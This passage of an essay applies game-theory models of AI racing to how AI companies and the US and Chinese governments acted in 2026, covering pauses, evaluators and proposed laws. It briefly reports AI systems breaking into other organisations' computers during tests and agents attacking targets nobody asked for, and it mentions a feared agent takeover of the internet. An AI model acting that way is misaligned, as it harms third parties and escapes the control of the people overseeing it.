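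*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The danger a leader should expect from a distant rival therefore depends on how hostile their relationship is as well as on how far behind the rival is.

In the running example, additional racers do not change the cooperation threshold. A side that races while everyone else pauses still wins for certain, so it still gains from racing only if the risk is below 10%. But holding back requires trusting every rival to do the same. At a risk of 20%, the required trust rises from 44% with one rival to 65% in each of two rivals who decide independently, and to 80% in each of four. If more racers also mean more danger, as in the 2016 model, the higher risk lowers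 the required trust.

The threshold also depends on how much danger has already built up. In one extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard continues after every firm has stopped. Stopping then protects a firm only from the extra hazard that further development would bring, so even a severe hazard cannot end the race if it has stopped growing. Firms that already expect disaster also have less future profit to protect, so they lose less by taking more risk. Companies may therefore be more willing to agree to a pause before they deploy dangerous systems than afterwards, even if the total risk is higher afterwards.

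### The thresholds after each change

The table applies each change separately to the running example. The last column gives the probability a side must assign to each rival holding back when the risk is 20%.

| Change | Cooperation threshold | Required trust at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 44% |
| The winner gives the loser 0.5 | 5% | 22% |
| The loser gains 0.5 at no cost to the winner | 10% | 38% |
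| The side that causes a catastrophe pays a penalty of 18 | 4% | none |
| A side that races loses a bond of 0.5 | 5% | 17% |
| Shared technology makes a joint pause worth 0.2 | 8% | 40% |
| A paused side can disable a racing rival half the time | 10% | none |
| The same, with a 2% chance of war | 6% | none |
| A side that pauses alone still wins one time in four | 5% | 22% |
| Three racers | 10% | 65% |
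| Five racers | 10% | 80% |

The penalty row assumes that somebody survives to collect the money, and the sharing and bond rows assume that the racer expects to pay. Two rivals who see a 7% risk could sustain a joint pause if each believed that a racer would have to pay out a half-share of the gains or forfeit the bond. Complete trust in each other would not be enough, because each would still gain by racing while the other paused.

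## Judging whether companies and governments reached the threshold in 2026

Leaders rarely say how much risk they think racing adds, so analysts have to infer it from their actions. In 2026, AI companies rewrote promises to pause, stopped some training and delayed more of it, while the US president refused to slow down. In this section, restraint means either slowing, which the companies call pacing, or stopping. Each has its own threshold, because a company can think the risk justifies slowing the race but not stopping it.

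### What conduct each threshold predicts

A racer below the cooperation threshold keeps racing even when its rivals hold back. Between the cooperation and unilateral thresholds, it offers to hold back if its rivals do, but it won't go first. Above the unilateral threshold, it holds back without waiting for its rivals.

Calls for regulation are harder to interpret, because a company that asks Congress to restrain the whole industry may be well below the cooperation threshold. In the running example, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at any risk above zero, so even a racer that sees a 5% risk gains from a law that stops everybody. Without a law, that racer breaks a voluntary agreement once it trusts its rival to keep it, whereas a racer that sees a 15% risk keeps the agreement. Better evidence would be a company that holds back voluntarily, keeps doing so while its rivals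 reciprocate, and lets them check.

A company may show or propose restraint for reasons other than perceived risk. It may stop training to repair a security failure, time an announcement for investors, or seek rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. It may also offer mutual restraint because it expects rivals to refuse.

### Anthropic's promise and the employees' letter

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner's unilateral threshold falls as its lead grows, which suggests a similar condition.

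The new wording also suits a company that only wants to avoid losing customers. Anthropic's conduct in the same months helps a little to distinguish the two motives. It held back its Mythos model from February to June. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can keep developing its next model while it delays a release.

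According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger wrote that the company would never have to keep this pledge, because one rival would always refuse. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to agree to stop on the same terms, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped. A company between the two thresholds would make this offer, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up.

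In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and that nobody has the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing does not commit them to any action.

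A letter can still matter if it changes what rivals believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Two rivals who both see enough danger to pause may still race if neither is sure the other sees it too, and signatures from senior people at competing companies reduce that doubt. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which implies that, in his opinion, no company had reached the threshold for stopping alone.

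Inaction is even harder to interpret than a letter. After the open letter of 2023 called for a six-month pause, no company paused. Lawfare's explanation is that none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. If he is right, a pause would have removed little risk and the companies were below the cooperation threshold, whereas if Lawfare is right, they may have been above it but lacked trust in each other.

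### Pauses after security failures

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

OpenAI was the first to pause. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on hold while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's extra monitoring also increased the monitored systems' use of computing power by about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as a concession in a contest. Any concession was brief, since OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August.

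Anthropic had paused some of its training by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

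None of these pauses depended on what rivals did, which is consistent with the companies being above the unilateral threshold. But a company whose systems have just broken into someone else's computers also has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits, worried customers and the need to find the fault. It might have paused even if it saw no risk of catastrophe.

The pauses also did little to help rivals trust each other, because a rival that cannot predict when a pause will start or end has no reason to plan around it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

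### Amodei's September essay and Sacks's dare

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

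Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. This does not slow anything by itself, but it is what a company between the two thresholds should do, because inspection reduces how much rivals need to trust each other. But inspection also exposes trade secrets to the evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter thezvi that the companies have since let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

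Amodei's own figures show why he also wants an agreement with China. He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down on their own, they could therefore rarely gain more than a year, and they would use up their entire lead to do it.

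Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He also said that it did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is some evidence that companies will reciprocate without a law, though only on inspection. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. With that qualification, a company could endorse the essay and still continue its research at full speed.

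David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means that a leading company shapes its industry's rules to keep competitors out. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

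Sacks's test would identify a company above the unilateral threshold. It cannot distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one that sees a 20% risk and expects its rivals to race, because both refuse to slow down first. The test makes more sense as a check on empty statements, since a company that slowed down alone would be making a sacrifice to back up its words.

### What the governments did

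Trump rejected a slowdown within days. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that the United States had to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He may see little danger, or he may value victory so highly that a moderate danger doesn't matter. In the running example, a leader who values winning at 3 instead of 1 has a cooperation threshold of 25%. Or he may see enough danger to join a pause but not trust China to keep it. He rejected a slowdown that might have let China catch up, so his refusal is better evidence of his unilateral threshold than of whether he would accept a joint, verified slowdown.

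The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Amodei's plan does combine talks with continued American export controls, so Beijing may see it as a proposal that China stop while in second place. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard has a higher cooperation threshold than an equal rival. Chinese leaders could therefore reject these terms even if they see as much danger as Amodei does.

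On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei credited the White House with the hotline and with encouraging further cooperation. A hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so a government far below the cooperation threshold could agree to one. But by reporting incidents, each government would learn how the other behaves in an emergency, and they could later use the hotline to discuss a breach of a pause.

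On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary. The accord shows that the administration accepts some inspection, which does not slow development, but rejects a slower pace. If the auditors see enough, they could provide the evidence that a later agreement between the companies would need.

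### What a six-week delay reveals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that six weeks is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

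On these figures, a six-week pause would use up half of Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival, if that lead were three months, and between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company's smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

The running example can show what such a choice implies about perceived risk. Suppose two level rivals are racing and one of them delays. The delay lowers its chance of coming first by d and reduces the risk of catastrophe from q to q − r. Without the delay, its expected payoff is −9q. With it, the payoff is

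−2d(1 − q + r) − 9(q − r).

The delay is therefore worthwhile when

r > 2d(1 − q)/(9 − 2d).

The table gives this minimum reduction in percentage points.

| Fall in the chance of coming first | Total risk 5% | Total risk 20% | Total risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 points | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 points | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

If a delay would lower a racer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the racer should still delay if doing so removes about 2 points of risk, whether it thinks the total risk is 5% or 20%. Anthropic's decision therefore suggests that Amodei thinks six weeks of safety work is worth more than the lost time, but it is almost no evidence of whether he puts the total risk above the 10% threshold. A company also loses less than a state by coming second, so even a smaller gain in safety could justify the delay.

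The slowdown is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would improve its models about 77% more in a year at that rate than in a year at the old one.

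### Commercial motives and Sacks's charge

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Heath had suggested in August that the stock market would react strongly if a listed company paused as OpenAI had. Investors evidently didn't treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss, but the rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock on the same day.

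The prospectus is more informative than the share price. On 26 October, before the listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. It listed the delay under risk factors and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. A company that delayed training only to impress investors would probably not describe the delay to them as a risk, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So commercial timing may explain why Amodei wrote an essay about the delay in late November, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay itself.

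According to Tech Trenches, however, the reason given in the prospectus was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company that cared only about winning would also want to stop rivals from stealing its work. Amodei later added better alignment as a reason, and UA.News reports that Anthropic is moving dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with over 100 more employees to follow. That shift is easier to explain by fear of the technology than by fear of theft. Still, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Evaluators with the promised access could check when the run starts and what the engineers did in the meantime.

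The law Amodei proposed in November is a better test of Sacks's charge than the September essay. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to build its successors. Audits burden small companies more than large ones, relative to their size, but the waiting period mostly burdens the leaders, because it applies only to companies that have such a model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company mainly seeking protection from competitors would probably ask for the opposite.

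One episode gives some reason to suspect regulatory capture. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, unlike this public debate. A company's fear of AI can also be sincere even if the company benefits from the rules it supports, because one that wanted everyone to slow down would support binding rules for competitors whether or not it profited from them.

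Anthropic has stated its position on a full stop more plainly than its position on slowing. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. That is a promise to stop unilaterally above some level of risk, but he gives no probability for that level. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part, and suspects that he would not. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to pausing because he distrusts China or because he sees too little danger.

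### OpenAI's conditional offer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and they think society could relax those limits as safety improves. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. They said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their view that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

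This is close to the conduct that the theory predicts between the two thresholds. OpenAI had already given something up by pausing, and was asking for assurance that others would do the same. It also offered to let rivals follow its progress by regularly publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes the figures hard to compare. UA.News adds that the proposal doesn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

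NDTV Profit also reports their statement that OpenAI would give up superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future. The statement covers only the case where loss of control is certain. To estimate their unilateral threshold, we would need to know what chance of losing control would make them stop while a rival continued.

### Did the incidents slow the race?

The order of events in 2026 is mixed evidence for Tan's prediction that limited disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter racers. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to its own systems, and it paused training within about a month. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July and reported a partial pause about a month later. OpenAI paused again after more disclosures in September. Every training pause came after an incident, so companies did respond to the incidents.

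Yet they kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and two more models on 9 November. A few weeks before the November essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. The incidents interrupted the race without ending it, roughly as Tan would expect, though Tan's model doesn't explain why companies paused.

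An incident imposes private costs on the company responsible, which Tan's cancellation leaves out. It can also change estimates of how safe AI is, but this has little effect in Tan's model. Suppose the investment is 0.1, as before, the follower gets nothing, and an incident lowers both sides' estimate of the probability that an AGI would be safe from 80% to 50%. The value at which each would deploy, for fear that the other would do so first, rises only from 0.13 to 0.2. This is still far below 1, the value of the AGI.

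Several features of 2026 weaken the test. The incidents were much smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, since Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The companies were also not choosing whether to deploy an AGI that would give one of them lasting control. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, and if its leaders believe that is possible, they have less reason to race after a warning than Tan assumes. It is also unclear how much the incidents influenced Anthropic. According to Fortune, the company began moving engineers to security work in April, three months before the first disclosure. Amodei says no incident caused the November delay, though one of his two reasons for slowing down in September was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The incidents may have affected him gradually, or he may have reached the same view from the speed of AI progress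 alone.

### Companies compared with governments

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than either government. They stopped some work to their own disadvantage, let in outside evaluators and offered to follow common rules. These actions are consistent with leaders who think a joint slowdown is better than the present race and who would probably join one if they trusted their competitors. They don't show that the leaders would accept a joint stop, because short unilateral delays are compatible with a wide range of perceived risk, including levels below the cooperation threshold for stopping. The evidence for Musk is weaker, because he endorsed pacing and then said research was unlikely to slow.

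The American and Chinese governments accepted talks, and the American government also accepted voluntary audits, but neither offered to limit its own development if the other did the same. The theory predicts this conduct when perceived risk is below the cooperation threshold, but distrust could also cause it above the threshold, as Trump's and Xi's reactions show.

Fear may explain some of the gap between companies and governments, since company leaders watched their own systems escape control while presidents heard about it from others. But incentives could produce the same gap even if both believed the risk was the same, because losing the race is usually worse for a state than for a company. American companies can also ask Congress to enforce a slowdown on all of them, whereas the United States and China have no higher authority to ask. The companies also made their larger offers conditional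 on governments that had shown little interest, so they gave up almost nothing by making them.

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's view that it would be "very bad" if the world treated the next four years like the last four. No government has yet tested such statements by offering the companies a joint stop with inspections and a common start date. Companies that refused the offer, or delayed while arguing over terms, would probably either be below the threshold or distrust the inspections, and private interviews could help distinguish the two. Anthropic's decision in January will be a smaller test. If it extends the delay while a competitor overtakes it, it will have given up far more for safety than six weeks, without any promise that the competitor will wait.
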